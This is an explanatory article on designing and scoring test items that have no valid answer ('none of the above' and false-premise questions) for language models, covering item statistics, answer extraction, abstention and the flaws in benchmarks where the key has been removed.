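# Test items with no valid answer: designing evaluations that credit recognising it

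## How a multiple-choice item works and how it is judged

In a small class of test questions, every answer offered is wrong or the question assumes something untrue, and the test-taker earns the mark by recognising this. The familiar example is the multiple-choice question that ends in "none of the above", which researchers in educational testing have argued over for decades. More recently, people who evaluate language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) have taken it up to find out whether a model can tell that no option is right or will pick one anyway.

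Testing specialists call a question, together with any answer options, an item. A rejection item is one whose credited response is that no valid answer exists. Rejection items include no-valid-option items, which are multiple-choice items whose substantive options are all wrong, and false-premise questions, which contain a false assumption ("In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?"). The vocabulary and statistics for judging such items come from ordinary multiple-choice testing.

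### One item in three versions

The question in a multiple-choice item is called the stem. An example is "What is the chemical symbol for potassium?", with the options P, Pt, K and Po. K is the key, the option that earns the mark, and the other three are distractors. A good distractor attracts people who do not know the answer. These three all begin with P, as "potassium" does, but they stand for phosphorus, platinum and polonium.

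"None of the above", or NOTA for short, can enter this item in two ways.

| Option | Ordinary version | NOTA as key | NOTA as distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | P | P |
| B | Pt | Pt | Pt |
| C | **K** | Po | **K** |
| D | Po | **None of the above** | None of the above |

Bold type marks the key. In the middle version the item writer has removed K, so a test-taker who knows the symbol will not find it and should choose D. In the last version K is back and D is wrong. The two NOTA versions look alike, and only someone who knows some chemistry can tell in which one D is correct.

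In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) built both NOTA versions from existing questions and gave them, along with the originals, to 28 language models. For the distractor version, they replaced one of the three wrong options at random, though elsewhere in the paper they describe NOTA as an added option. The difference matters a little because replacing an option keeps the chance of a lucky guess at one in four, whereas adding a fifth lowers it to one in five.

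### Four statistics

An item's quality shows in the pattern of responses to it. In an invented example, eight people take a four-item test, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

| Test-taker | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Eva | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
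| Finn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Difficulty (p)* | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
| *Discrimination index (D)* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| *Item-total correlation (r)* | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.52 | |

Item difficulty, written p, is the share of test-takers who answer the item correctly. Six of the eight got item 1 right, so its p is 6/8, or 0.75. The name is misleading because a high "difficulty" means an easy item, and even specialists get this wrong. Tam and colleagues write at one point that harder items have higher p-values. This p is unrelated to the p-value of a significance test. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), the manual of the US National Board of Medical Examiners, advises that items with p above 0.95 or below 0.30 give little information about the group as a whole.

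Two items can be equally hard and still differ in how well they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The discrimination index measures this by comparing the two ends of the class. Rank everyone by total score, take the top 27% and the bottom 27%, and compute

$$D = \frac{U - L}{N}$$

where U is the number in the upper group who got the item right, L the number in the lower group who did, and N the size of one group. Here 27% of eight is about two, so Ada and Ben face Gus and Hana. Both of the strong pair got item 2 right and neither of the weak pair did, which gives D = (2 − 0)/2 = 1. On item 3 Gus was also right, and D falls to (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. For real tests Tam and colleagues take values above 0.20 as acceptable and values above 0.30 to 0.40 as very good. Groups of two make extreme values easy to reach.

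The index ignores everyone in the middle. The item-total correlation uses the whole class, correlating success on the item with the total score:

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M}{\sigma_X}\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

M₁ is the average total score of the people who got the item right, M is the average total of everyone, and σ_X is the standard deviation of the totals. In the table, M is 2 and σ_X is 1.118. The four people who got item 2 right averaged 2.75, so r = (2.75 − 2)/1.118 = 0.67. For item 3, M₁ is 2.5 and r is 0.45.

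The total includes the item itself, so every item correlates partly with its own score. NBME accepts totals with or without the item. The choice hardly matters in a long test, but this test has only four items. Against the total of the other three, the correlation for item 2 drops to 0.29 and that for item 3 drops to zero. A negative correlation is worse, because it means that weaker test-takers do better on the item than stronger ones. A common cause is a wrong key. If an option marked wrong on a NOTA-keyed item is actually right, the best-informed test-takers will choose it and lose the mark.

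KR-20, short for Kuder-Richardson Formula 20, describes the test as a whole. It estimates reliability, meaning how consistently the items measure whatever they measure:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

The test has k = 4 items, and p_i is the difficulty of item i. Each product p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance of one item, and the four products add up to 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.875. The variance of the total scores is 1.25, so KR-20 = (4/3)(1 − 0.875/1.25) = 0.40. If success on one item were unrelated to success on another, the item variances would add up to the variance of the totals, and KR-20 would be zero. When the same people tend to succeed across items, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises. Tam and colleagues give 0.70 as the usual minimum and 0.90 as the level of a highly reliable test. A value of 0.40 is unsurprising for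 four items, since NBME suggests that a reproducible score typically needs 100 or more.

All of these numbers depend on who took the test as well as on the items. If only chemists answered the potassium item, p would rise to 1 and D would fall to 0. Tam and colleagues tested 28 language models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a far wider range of ability than one classroom holds. That range probably explains much of why their KR-20 values averaged 0.93 or higher in every subject category. High reliability also doesn't establish what a test measures. If some test-takers tend to choose NOTA and others avoid it, a test full of NOTA items could measure that habit very reliably.

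### Why item-writing guides warn against NOTA

A test's construct is what it is meant to measure, such as knowledge of chemistry. Differences in scores that come from anything else are called construct-irrelevant variance. Long, tangled options can add to it, because a chemistry score then partly reflects reading speed. *Item analysis and evaluation using a four-parameter logistic model* (Świst, 2015) describes the usual cause, a flaw in the writing that makes an item harder or easier than its writer intended, so that the score understates or overstates what people know.

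Item-writing guides exist largely to keep such flaws out, and most of them list NOTA as one. The best-known list, *A Taxonomy of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules* (Haladyna and Downing, 1989), draws 43 rules from 46 textbooks and other sources. Rule 30 is to avoid "none of the above" or use it sparingly. The rule was based on agreement among textbooks, which Haladyna and Downing called "validity by consensus" and which is weaker support than an experiment. In *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) checked a shorter list of 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews published since 1990. They softened the rule to using NOTA "carefully", but still advised against "all of the above".

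College Board, which runs the Advanced Placement exams in the United States, still advises against the option outright. Schmauder, Daugherty and colleagues (2025), in *The Art and Science of Item Writing*, also recommend avoiding it in general, on the grounds that it can create ambiguity and encourage guessing.

The best argument for the ban on "none of the above" (NOTA) concerns items that ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one. Many medical questions are like this: a vignette describes a patient, several diagnoses are possible, and the key is the most likely one. If NOTA is an option, the student must also weigh the best listed answer against everything the writer left out. NBME points out that a well-informed student can often think of something better than the intended key, and so choose NOTA and lose the mark. Its example asks for the most appropriate drug for a distressed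 newborn, with NOTA as the key. NBME suggests replacing NOTA with "No pharmacotherapy is indicated at this time", which commits the student to a definite medical judgement.

A second objection applies even when the answer is exact. Someone who wrongly believes that the symbol for potassium is Pm will not find it among P, Pt and Po, so they will choose "none of the above" and get full credit. The Coast Guard's *Testing (continued)*, a page of instructions for test writers, advises against NOTA because when it is the key, nobody can tell whether the student knew the right answer.

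Using NOTA as the key does have an advantage, because a test-taker cannot then succeed merely by recognising a familiar right answer. Świst notes that this is particularly useful in mathematics, where it discourages people from picking the nearest number without doing the calculation. The two objections to it also look weaker when considered separately. The first has little force against a question like the one about potassium, which has exactly one answer. The force of the second depends on what the tester set out to measure, since that determines which variance is irrelevant. The objection is serious if the construct is chemistry. It is less so if the construct is the ability to see that none of the listed options is right, because the person who believed the answer was Pm did see that, though for a bad reason.

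### Giving the test to a language model

To give a language model a multiple-choice item, the evaluator writes a prompt containing the stem, the lettered options and usually some instructions, and the model continues the text. MMLU, a widely used source of items, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Tam and colleagues found that 352 of them, about 2.5%, already had "none of the above" (NOTA) among their four options.

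The evaluator can ask for the letter at once or let the model write out its reasoning first, a practice known as chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt may also fix the form of the reply ("Answer: C") or include a few solved examples. Then someone, or more often some program, has to decide which letter the model chose. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared three ways of doing this:

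- Read the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D as its next piece of text, and take the highest. This always produces a letter, so the model has no way to decline.
- Search the written reply for set patterns such as "The answer is C".
- Give the reply to a second language model trained to pick out the intended answer.

Whatever the method, accuracy is the share of items on which the extracted letter matches the key:

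$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_i = a_i]$$

Here N is the number of items, a_i is the key for item i, and ĉ_i is the extracted letter. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. In the table of eight test-takers, accuracy is computed across a row and item difficulty down a column.

The formula uses the extracted letter, which may differ from the answer the model gave. Molfese and colleagues ran eight small models on a corrected subset of MMLU and had people read 1,000 of the replies. Pattern matching failed to find a letter in 0.6% of replies when the prompt fixed the form of the answer and in 8.2% when the models reasoned first. Each failure counted as a wrong answer. But when a second model extracted the letters, average accuracy was lower with the fixed form (58.0%) than with reasoning (60.3%).

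The second-model method agreed best with the human readers, but it typically erred by supplying a letter where the readers had found no valid answer, which is a problem for rejection items. In one reply, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, but finished with "B. Africa". The readers' rules counted such a reply as invalid, while the extractor accepted a letter. Molfese and colleagues then built 1,000 self-contradicting replies like this one, and the better of their two extractors flagged 1.9% of them. On other replies that chose nothing, the extractors often answered the question themselves. The tested models and the extractors had at most 8 billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different for current systems. Even so, if a model replies that none of the options is right, an extractor could record the reply as C, and the results would wrongly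 show that the model had chosen an option.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues brought the format to language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They replaced the last option of existing questions with "none of the above" to test whether a model can judge each option on its own or only rank the options against one another.

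## What rejecting a question means, and what a score would have to show

When a model picks "none of the above" on one of the questions that Kadavath and colleagues altered, that choice alone doesn't show whether it evaluated the other options or guessed. Free-text replies can be just as hard to interpret, because "I can't answer that" fits at least five situations.

### Five replies that look alike

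One way to tell the five apart is to ask what would have to change before a direct answer became the right response.

| Response | Example question | Example reply | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the options | What is 0 + 0? A. 1, B. 4 | "Neither. It's 0." | The options |
| Rejecting a false premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | "Leopards don't have wings." | The question's assumption |
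| Calling the question underspecified, or its answer unknown | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | "Which one?" | The detail in the question, or the state of human knowledge |
| Abstaining from ignorance | Which joke did an editor remove from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008? | "I don't know." | What the test-taker knows |
| Refusing on policy grounds | Write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. | "I can't help with that." | The rules the model follows |

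Rejecting the options and rejecting a premise are the only kinds of rejection that mean no valid answer exists. The *Casino Royale* question has more than one right answer, because more than one film has that title. An unsolved problem in mathematics may have exactly one right answer that nobody has found. The Wikipedia joke is in an edit history, where a model with web access might find it.

Evaluators often merge these replies. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses the leopard question in its instructions to the language model that marks replies. Those instructions count both "Leopards don't have wings" and "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as abstention. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, likewise treats "None of the above" and "I cannot answer" as the same response. Merging is fine for counting how often a model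 abstains, but it's a poor fit for testing recognition, since nothing in the apologetic reply suggests that the model noticed the question's false premise.

Models also seem to process some of these replies in similar ways. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched questions: one about something made up or unverifiable, one that a safety policy forbids, and an answerable partner for each. For each kind of refusal, they calculated the average direction in which a model's internal activity changed between the answerable questions and the refused ones. In six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

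Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) added directions of this kind to the activity of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, whose examples include the film and the lock. Adding the direction for one kind of abstention also changed how often the model abstained for other reasons. A general tendency to decline would explain both results. If that tendency were strong, a model could do well on rejection items without judging any question correctly.

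### Hard cases

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models sums with only wrong options, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. These sums are so easy that ignorance could hardly excuse a wrong answer. A reply of "A" is a forced choice, meaning that the model picked a listed option although none was valid. A reply of "0" is less clear, because it doesn't mention the options. Góral and colleagues gave it credit, which seems right because anyone who writes 0 when offered 1 and 4 has rejected both. They also gave such sums to people, who typed their answers. One person replied to 6 + 8, with the options 15 and 16, by typing a question mark, which could be an objection or confusion.

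For the winged leopards question, AbstentionBench's marking instructions list "Yes, leopards are very fast and faster than most birds" as a failure. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) treats failures like this as answers to a different question from the one asked, in this case perhaps one about how fast real leopards run. A bare "No" is harder to classify. It's true in a sense, because no leopard outflies a bird, but it doesn't show that the model noticed the false assumption. If the question is about an imaginary animal, speculating is a good response. Kirichenko and colleagues left openly counterfactual questions out of their collection for a similar reason.

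A model that says "none" because it knows nothing about the subject has rejected the question in words, but it may not have recognised that the question has no valid answer. One way to find out is to ask it for a reason. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports both how often a model abstained on unanswerable maths problems and how often it correctly explained why they had no answer.

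Such explanations go wrong in both directions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, found that models unable to answer the question about the Wikipedia joke frequently called it "vague" or "unverifiable", when the problem was their own lack of knowledge. When a word problem left out a necessary quantity, models often substituted symbols for the missing numbers and then attributed the failure to their own inability to work them out, rather than to the missing information.

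A question about something invented can be both beyond a model's knowledge and based on a false premise. Itai and colleagues use "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" as an example of a question beyond the model's knowledge, because the novel is made up, but the question also falsely assumes that the novel exists. A model that has never seen the title can't easily tell an invented book from an obscure one, so it can honestly reply "I don't know that novel", but may be right only by luck if it says "there is no such novel".

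A model may also pick a listed option while stating that it's wrong. Asked for 59 + 63 with the options 117 and 123, Claude 3 Haiku worked out 122 and then answered "B. 123" without saying that the option was wrong. A marker who sees only the letter records a forced choice, even though the model had plainly worked out the correct sum. Góral and colleagues decided that in awkward cases a letter followed by a different answer would count as a rejection. Under a literal reading of this rule, "B, but the sum is 122" counts as a rejection and "The sum is 122, so B" does not. It would be safer to record both the letter chosen and whether the reply calls the options wrong. If the prompt required a letter, a letter with an objection is about the best reply available.

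### Judging the answer and judging the question

A fluent reply can fail because the answer is wrong or because nobody should answer the question as it stands. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether the same signal detects both failures.

Wagner gave each of five small models (2 to 14 billion parameters) up to 300 questions from the SelfAware benchmark, half of them answerable and half unanswerable. Wagner sorted the results into answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. For each question, Wagner recorded the model's internal state just before it replied and its confidence, based on the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. Wagner then used simple classifiers to try to predict, from each of these measures, whether the answer was right and whether the question was answerable.

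| Source of the prediction | Was the answer right? | Was the question answerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The figures are AUROC values, given as ranges over the five models. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, but poorly whether the question had an answer. In Gemma 2 2B, average confidence in standardised units was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. The last two are too close to distinguish wrong answers from unanswerable questions. For a score built from the model's internal state, the averages for the same three groups were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90.

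The near-perfect values for the internal state should be discounted, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from the others in subject and vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words in each question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore also used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. On CREPE, the words alone gave only 0.59. The internal-state classifiers fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, and the confidence classifiers to between 0.50 and 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.43 to 0.67. The gap therefore persists on natural questions, but the ability to recognise a false assumption looks modest, at least in models this small.

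Ren and colleagues studied a related distinction using models' self-reports. They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them to answer each one or give it one of two labels. "Data uncertain" meant that the question was ambiguous or lacked information, and "model uncertain" meant that the question had an answer but the model couldn't reach it. They scored each label with F1, which is high only if a model uses the label in most cases where it applies and rarely elsewhere. On factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for data uncertainty and 29.0 for model uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4's scores were closer together, at 74.2 and 67.4.

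The low figures can reflect confident wrong answers as well as answers that wrongly fault the question, because Ren and colleagues counted every answerable question that a model failed as a case for "model uncertain". Their training experiment is better evidence that the abilities are separate. Training a 4-billion-parameter model only on answerable maths problems barely changed its accuracy on reasoning problems (72.3% to 72.7%), but reduced its F1 for data uncertainty on those problems from 68.6 to 21.4. Training that also rewarded correct labels kept the F1 for data uncertainty at 68.5 and raised the F1 for model uncertainty from 23.3 to 53.5.

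### Could one threshold be enough?

Someone could reply that a single number covers all of this. Let p be the probability that the answer a model would give is correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule with a threshold τ, under which a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. The expected score from answering is

$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$$

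so answering pays exactly when p exceeds τ. If a question has no valid answer, no direct answer could be correct. Then p is zero and the rule favours abstaining, whatever the reason. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that mainstream benchmarks state such a threshold in their instructions.

A single signal can partly identify unanswerable questions. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly ten models favoured a word that begins an answer over a word that begins an abstention. Across three datasets, this margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, though it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) reports that abstaining when uncertain helped with wrong answers, unanswerable questions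 and unsafe requests. But it used one measure of uncertainty for wrong answers and another for unanswerable questions, which somewhat weakens the case for a single number.

But a model's measured confidence isn't the p in the formula. Wagner compared several policies for deciding when to answer, all required to keep both kinds of error within fixed limits. With Llama 3.1 8B, a threshold on confidence let through 31% of the correct answers. Separate thresholds on confidence and answerability let through 75%, and a single learned score that combined the two signals let through 81%. The test set held only 16 correct answers, so the gap between 75% and 81% is one question. Still, the combined score supports part of the opposing view. One number can be enough to decide whether to answer, if it includes information about the question.

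A rule that only covers when to abstain isn't enough to test recognition, because rejecting a question is itself an answer, and a well-informed test-taker can be sure of it. Someone who knows the symbol for potassium and sees only P, Pt and Po should choose "none of the above" with near certainty, while someone who knows no chemistry should abstain. The rule treats these two people alike.

### From a score to a claim

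Suppose a model rejects 90 of 100 items that supposedly have no valid answer. We need six premises to conclude from this that it can recognise when a question has no valid answer.

1. The items have no valid answer. This fails if a listed option is defensible or the question turns out to be answerable. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped one dataset because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions had answers.

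2. The model had the knowledge to see this. It may have rejected out of ignorance, or failed to reject because it didn't know the facts. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) checked the premises separately and found that the models of the time mostly judged them correctly, yet failed on the questions built on them.

3. The response was not a general readiness to reject. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the questions that contained one and 57% of the sound ones.

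4. No surface clue gave the answer away. If a test writer makes questions unanswerable by cutting out their background information, for instance, a model could succeed by rejecting whatever is short.

5. The instructions and scoring allowed rejection without dictating it. "Respond solely with A or B" forbids it, and in one experiment by Góral and colleagues removing that line raised the share of credited replies from 9% to 84%. Wording can also push the other way. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that a line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% in 12 versions of small models, on questions that did have answers. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

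6. The result carries over to questions without options. A model may be good at crossing out wrong options and still accept a false premise in conversation. Even among AbstentionBench's own datasets, the share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ran from nearly all to nearly none.

A model that can't recognise invalid questions may still score high if it rejects questions out of habit or picks up on a telltale clue. A model that can recognise them may score low if it lacks the relevant knowledge or the prompt demands a letter. In the standard version of the sums set by Góral and colleagues, GPT-4o rejected the wrong options 0% of the time, although it scored 100% when the right option was present. A lack of knowledge can't explain that result, but the instruction to respond only with A or B might.

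## Making sure that no option is right

Evaluators make most no-valid-option items by taking a multiple-choice question from an existing benchmark, deleting the option marked correct and counting every remaining option as wrong. For a sizeable minority of questions, at least one remaining option is also right, so a model that picks a listed option may be correct.

### Correct answers and best answers

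Tam and colleagues give an example from MMLU. The question is what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed far enough to have the basic structure of its kind. The options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, and the key is "a fetus". If "none of the above" replaces the key, a sensible test-taker may well choose "an embryo", the stage just before. A strict biologist could still insist on "none of the above", but the question wasn't written to settle that dispute, because nobody had to decide how wrong "an embryo" was while "a fetus" was an option.

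Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, distinguish single-correct-answer items, in which every distractor is wrong, from single-best-answer items, in which more than one option is acceptable and the key is the most appropriate. Deleting the key from a single-correct-answer item leaves no right option. For example, if K is removed from a question asking for the symbol for potassium, P is still wrong. In a single-best-answer item, the next-best option becomes the answer. The same can happen when the options form a scale. Tam and colleagues mention a question about which size of cannula (a tube inserted into a vein) to use, where the next size would become the natural choice if the correct size were removed.

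Even in mathematics, where answers are exact, a question can have more than one right option. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found a question about a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots that asks for the ratio of toucans to parrots. The key is 1:4 (printed as "1:04"), but 15:60 is also among the ten options. The two ratios are equal, so the original question already had two right answers.

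A wrong key can also leave a correct option in the item after the keyed one is deleted. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark contains errors. One question asks for the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, and its key is to send in EU and US army teams. Deleting that option would remove a wrong answer and leave the right one in place. A few questions were already no-valid-option items by accident, possibly because someone had dropped the right answer when cutting five options to four.

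Ordinary quality checks don't solve the problem. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, requires a question to have exactly one best answer. The zoo question breaks this rule, but the fetus question satisfies it and becomes faulty only when its correct answer is removed.

### How evaluators screen the questions

The simplest filter checks only the wording. *None of the Others* (2025) used a script to remove MMLU questions whose options already included "none of the above", "all of the above" or something similar, which left 13,470 of 14,042 questions. Such a script would keep both the fetus question and the zoo question.

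Elhady and colleagues instead trained a classifier to find best-answer items. They sampled 4,000 questions from four benchmarks and had GPT-4o-mini label each one. A small language model, BERT, learned from 3,000 of these labels, and the researchers labelled the other 1,000 questions by hand as a check. The classifier's recall, meaning the share of the best-answer items that it found, was 98.9%. It then gave these shares for six benchmarks:

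| Benchmark | Best-answer items |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 20.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with more options) | 16.8% |
| MMLU-Redux (the questions that Gema and colleagues checked) | 14.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 5.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.2% |

The recall figure is less reliable than it looks. Elhady and colleagues found by hand that best-answer items made up between 3.3% and 17.3% of each of the four benchmarks. If each benchmark supplied 250 of the 1,000 questions, there were about 92 best-answer items, and a recall of 98.9% means that the classifier missed one. The researchers had also tuned GPT-4o-mini's instructions on these same questions, which probably raised the recall. They conclude that about 1% of WiCkeD items have a wrong key, but this is a mistake, because the missed 1.1% is a share of the best-answer items and so a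 much smaller share of all items. Their estimate also covers only one kind of fault, since the classifier was not trained to find wrong keys like the one in the Ebola question.

WiCkeD leaves best-answer items unchanged, so that each benchmark stays the same size. In every other item, it replaces a randomly chosen option with "None of the above". This changes about 80% of the questions in MMLU, but removes the correct answer from only about a quarter of those. "None of the above" is therefore right for roughly one question in five, and a WiCkeD score mostly reflects performance on questions that still list a valid answer.

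Tam and colleagues wrote four rules for when "none of the above" can replace a key:

- The question has a single exact answer.
- It tests precise knowledge, for which an approximation won't do.
- It concerns a fact or definition that someone can verify.
- The options exclude one another and don't form a natural sequence.

GPT-4o applied the rules after seeing five worked examples. On average it accepted 60% of the questions in a subject, with the highest rate in science and mathematics (73%) and the lowest in the social sciences (50%). According to the paper, a question must meet all the rules, but the prompt told GPT-4o to accept a question that met any of them. The fetus question asks for a definition, so GPT-4o could accept it under the third rule alone, even though the fourth rule is meant to exclude it.

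The check on GPT-4o's labels has a more serious problem. On a sample of 200 questions, Tam and colleagues report that the model and human annotators agreed 72.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance never raises the figure, so kappa cannot exceed P_o, and a kappa of 0.82 is impossible when P_o is 0.724. The preprint by Tam and colleagues and the published version give the same two numbers. If the model and the annotators each accepted 60% of questions, P_e would be 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Agreement of 72.4% would then give a mediocre kappa of about 0.43, while a kappa of 0.82 would need agreement of about 91%. Without knowing which number is wrong, readers can't tell whether the filter is good or disagrees with the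 annotators on about a quarter of the questions.

Kim and Jung had ChatGPT and Gemini each solve every question, compare its answer with the key, and look for any other option that was equivalent to the key or could still be right. They then reviewed the candidates and made the final decisions themselves.

| Reason for exclusion | Mathematics (MMLU-Pro) | Mixed subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or doubtful key | 47 | 26 |
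| Another option could be right | 72 | 34 |
| Total excluded | 119 of 1,237 (9.6%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |

They excluded questions conservatively, so some of these may be good. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) uses a narrower check, in which a model is given the answer key and checks whether any other option is also fully correct. Options that are only partly true don't count. This check should flag 15:60, but it could easily pass "an embryo".

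In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced each key with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer in 68 of them. The loss of nearly a third is unsurprising because, as Dolan (2025) describes them in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, the items ask for the most appropriate next step, which is best-answer wording. One of the 68 concerns a newborn with a foot that turns inward, a condition that usually corrects itself, and the deleted key was "Reassurance".

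Only one clinician decided which 68 questions to keep, and a second might have chosen differently. The confidence limits that Bedi and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/74, not 1/68, so they may have calculated the limits on an earlier selection of 74 questions.

These procedures remove very different shares of questions, even from the same benchmark. Of the MMLU questions, the wording filter removed 4%, Kim and Jung 15%, the WiCkeD classifier 20%, and GPT-4o under the four rules about 40%. The samples and aims differ a little, but two papers that both report results on "MMLU with the key removed" may be using rather different tests.

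### What faulty items do to a score

Kim and Jung published their results both before and after filtering, so the effect of the faulty questions is visible. They let each model choose an option or abstain, told it to abstain if no option was correct, and counted every choice of a listed option as a forced choice. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that nearly every reply could be scored.

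| Model | Forced choices, all 1,237 questions | Forced choices, 1,118 kept questions | Share of apparent failures that came from excluded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 16.0% | 9.9% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 17.5% | 11.6% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.2% | 14.4% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.3% | 20.7% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.7% | 31.0% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.4% | 52.2% | 15% |

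Gemini 3.0 Flash made about 198 forced choices on the full set of 1,237 questions (16.0%) and about 111 on the 1,118 left after exclusions (9.9%). The 119 excluded questions, fewer than a tenth of the total, therefore accounted for about 87 of its apparent failures, or 44%. The same questions accounted for only 15% of the apparent failures by GPT-4.1-nano, which made many more mistakes of its own.

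On the mixed MMLU questions, filtering lowered GPT-5-mini's rate from 52.2% to 46.5%. Kim and Jung argue that ambiguous items can't explain all the remaining forced choices, and their argument is persuasive for the mathematics set. Faulty questions could account for Gemini's 111 remaining forced choices only if the filter had missed nearly as many of these questions as it removed.

Items wrongly labelled as having no valid answer lower the scores of strong models most. For example, a hypothetical test might have 100 items labelled this way, five of which do list a right option. A perfect test-taker chooses that option on all five and scores 95, while one who rejects every option without reading scores 100.

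Suppose that a model scores 93. If it chose the right option on all five faulty items, it lost five marks unfairly and made only two real mistakes on the 95 sound items, an error rate of 2.1%. If it rejected every option on all five, it gained five marks that it didn't deserve and made seven real mistakes on the sound items, an error rate of 7.4%. The second rate is more than three times the first, but both cases produce the same score. For a model that scores 50, the error rate would be between 47% and 53%, a difference that hardly matters.

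In general, if f is the share of faulty items, S the score, and w the share of faulty items that the model rejects, its real success rate on sound items is

$$r = \frac{S - fw}{1 - f}$$

Since w is unknown, r can lie anywhere in a range of width f/(1 − f), or about five percentage points when f is 5%. Adding more items of the same quality doesn't narrow that range, because the errors are in the key and don't average out. A gap of two or three points between two strong models could therefore come entirely from how each responds to the faulty items.

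### The trouble with letting models choose

Using a model as the filter may favour questions that models find clear. A screening model that can't solve a hard problem may mark the key as wrong. It may also mistake a tempting distractor for a second right answer. This second mistake is worse for a test of rejection, which needs tempting distractors most. If the filter removes them, the models being tested will look better at rejecting bad options than they are.

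Kim and Jung's results fit this worry and the innocent explanation equally well. After filtering, all nine models they tested on mathematics also did better on the original questions, with the key present. Their figures imply that GPT-5 matched the key on only about 54% of the excluded questions, compared with 98.3% of the others. Either wrong keys or unusually hard questions would produce that pattern.

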